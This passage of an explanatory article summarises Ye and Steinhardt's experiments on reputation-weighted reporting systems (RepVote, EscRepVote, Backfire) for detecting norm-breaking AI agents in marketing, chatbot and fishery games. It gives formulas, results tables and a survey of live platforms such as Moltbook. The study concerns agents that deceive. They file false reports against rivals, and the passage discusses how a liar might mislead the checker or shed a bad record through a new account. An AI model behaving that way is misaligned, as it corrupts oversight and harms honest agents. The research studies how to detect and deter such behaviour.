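reliability = (α + v) / (α + β + v + f)

Ye and Steinhardt set α at 2 and β at 1, so each newcomer starts with a reliability of 2/3, as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one. Each report adds the reporter's reliability to a suspicion score for the reported agent, and the checker acts only when that score reaches 2/3. The score then resets to zero, and the platform updates the record of every agent that contributed to it.

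A newcomer can trigger a check with a single report. After one false report, its reliability falls to 2/4, or 0.5, and to trigger another check it needs support from another agent or has to report the same target again. But an agent that files two valid reports for every false one can keep its reliability at 2/3 and go on lying indefinitely.

EscRepVote makes each further false report cost more. The first counts as k false reports, the second as 2k and the third as 3k, which gives

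reliability = (α + v) / (α + β + v + k × f(f + 1)/2)

When k is 3, a newcomer's reliability falls from 0.67 to 2/6, or 0.33, after its first false report. It falls to 2/12, or 0.17, after the second and to 2/21, or 0.10, after the third. Without reports from other agents, the newcomer would then have to report the same target seven times to trigger a check.

The table shows the reliability of an agent that has filed only false reports. The numbers in brackets show how many valid reports it would need to get back to 2/3. The middle column triples the weight of every false report without escalating it. Ye and Steinhardt analysed this version mathematically.

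| False reports | Equal weight (RepVote) | Triple weight | Triple and escalating (EscRepVote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 (2) | 0.33 (6) | 0.33 (6) |
| 2 | 0.40 (4) | 0.22 (12) | 0.17 (18) |
| 3 | 0.33 (6) | 0.17 (18) | 0.10 (36) |

An agent that files 100 reports and wants to keep its reliability at 2/3 can include 33 false ones under equal weighting, 14 under triple weighting and 5 under escalation.

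Escalation eventually harms honest reporters too, though a 15-round game is too short to show it. The formula treats mistakes the same as lies, and Ye and Steinhardt prove that any agent with a constant share of rejected reports eventually loses all its reliability. If the checker rejects 5 per cent of an honest agent's reports, the agent's reliability is 0.68 after 100 reports and 0.20 after 1,000. A long-running platform would end up ignoring its most active honest reporters unless old mistakes expired, as warnings do in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market.

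### Results in 12 settings

Ye and Steinhardt tested all five designs in the three games against each of the four types of bad agent, with eight repetitions. They scored each design by how much faster it removed agents that broke a norm than agents that didn't. Random removal would score 1. A design that steadily removes agents until 60 per cent of violators and 20 per cent of the others are gone would score 3.

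| Game and type of bad agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, hint of abuse | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing, told to abuse | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
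| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, hint of abuse | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to abuse | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, hint of abuse | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, told to abuse | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

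EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and never scored below 1.77. Backfire came first in five, more than any other design, but also had the lowest score in the table, 0.72.

All five of Backfire's wins were against agents whose prompts suggested or demanded abuse. Those agents filed so many false reports that Backfire removed them. Fine-tuned agents lied less blatantly, so more of the reporters that Backfire removed were honest. These honest reporters had either made a mistake or had a report wrongly rejected by the checker. EscRepVote never removes an agent for a false report, which protects honest reporters but makes it slower against blatant abuse. Ye and Steinhardt recommend EscRepVote to designers who don't know what kind of bad agent to expect.

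Many of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. When Ye and Steinhardt varied the penalty factor k, they ran EscRepVote again with k at 3 but only four repetitions. Its score against fine-tuned marketing agents was 3.40, up from 2.76, a larger change than its lead over RepVote in that setting. In the fishery with fine-tuned agents, it scored 4.47 with k at 3, 8.93 with k at 5 and 5.33 with k at 7, which doesn't suggest that k has a consistent effect. EscRepVote did beat RepVote in ten of the 12 settings, and that result and the mathematics support escalation better than any single comparison does.

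EscRepVote, which uses agents' records, needed less checking than Checked in eight settings, by up to 37 per cent, but needed 71 per cent more in another.

The score also doesn't measure how many agents a design removes. A design that removes 6 per cent of violators and 2 per cent of other agents scores 3, the same as one that removes 60 per cent and 20 per cent. A design with a good score could also remove many innocent agents on a platform where few agents misbehave. With a score of 3, about three in four of the agents removed are violators if half of all agents are, but about six in seven are innocent if only one agent in 20 is a violator. A platform with fewer violators should also get fewer false reports, so the share of innocent agents among those removed might be lower, but Ye and Steinhardt tested only an even mix of violators and other agents.

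Some of the agents counted as innocent were probably guilty. The judge that decided who had broken a norm missed 20 to 24 per cent of the violators that a more expensive judge found. In the fishery, the more expensive judge found violations by more than a third of the agents that the first had cleared. Some reports that counted as false were therefore accurate. The marketing norms also don't cover false reports, so an agent that advertised honestly but lied about its rivals could count as good, and its removal by Backfire would be scored as a mistake.

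### Filtering out lies without deterring them

These experiments test whether a platform can recognise false reports, but they provide little evidence about whether agents would stop filing them. Agents learn from the prompt that a reported agent may be banned, but not that a false report may harm the reporter. Each round they see a list of banned agents, but not why those agents were banned or whether the checker upheld their own reports, so an agent whose reliability has fallen to 0.10 has no direct way of knowing it.

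Telling agents the rules might make Backfire work better, since a liar would then know that it risks removal. It would help EscRepVote less, because a false reporter there loses only influence over future checks. By the deterrence condition, an agent that doesn't value that influence still gains from lying as long as the checker sometimes accepts its false reports.

The experiments also can't show whether punishment reforms agents, because each agent is good or bad from the start and removal is permanent. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' graduated fines at least let firms recover their standing, and the firms were told what would count as improvement. Ye and Steinhardt suggest trying temporary suspensions or reduced visibility, which would do less harm to agents punished by mistake but would also deter less.

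How much an agent's record matters depends on how accurate the checker is. If the checker never made a mistake, Checked would never remove an innocent agent, and reliability scores would only save money. Qwen3-0.6B is a weak checker, so a better one might narrow the gap between the designs. The checker might also face harder tests, because it reads the reporter's stated reason, which gives a capable liar a chance to mislead it. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that they didn't test agents that set out to attack the checker.

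Agents in these games also can't come back under a new name. On an open platform, an agent with a reliability of 0.10 could open a new account and start again at 0.67. Reliability scores therefore need accounts that are hard to replace, or newcomers that start with less influence. Giving newcomers less influence would make it harder for honest ones to report anything.

### Reporting on live platforms

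Live platforms for AI agents use some of these ideas, but there is little sign of reliability scores for reporters. Agents rarely penalise each other on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found only 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments, and describes limited review of reports and no weighting of votes by trust. Agents do sometimes object in words. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that risky instructions were more likely to draw replies that enforced norms. *MoltNet* (2026) looked at 60 communities that discussed automated token-minting posts without being overrun by them, and found complaints about the posts in half. ClawHub, a marketplace for add-ons that give agents new skills, lets signed-in users report listings. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* warns that abuse of reporting can lead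 to action against the reporter's account, which is closer to Backfire than to EscRepVote.
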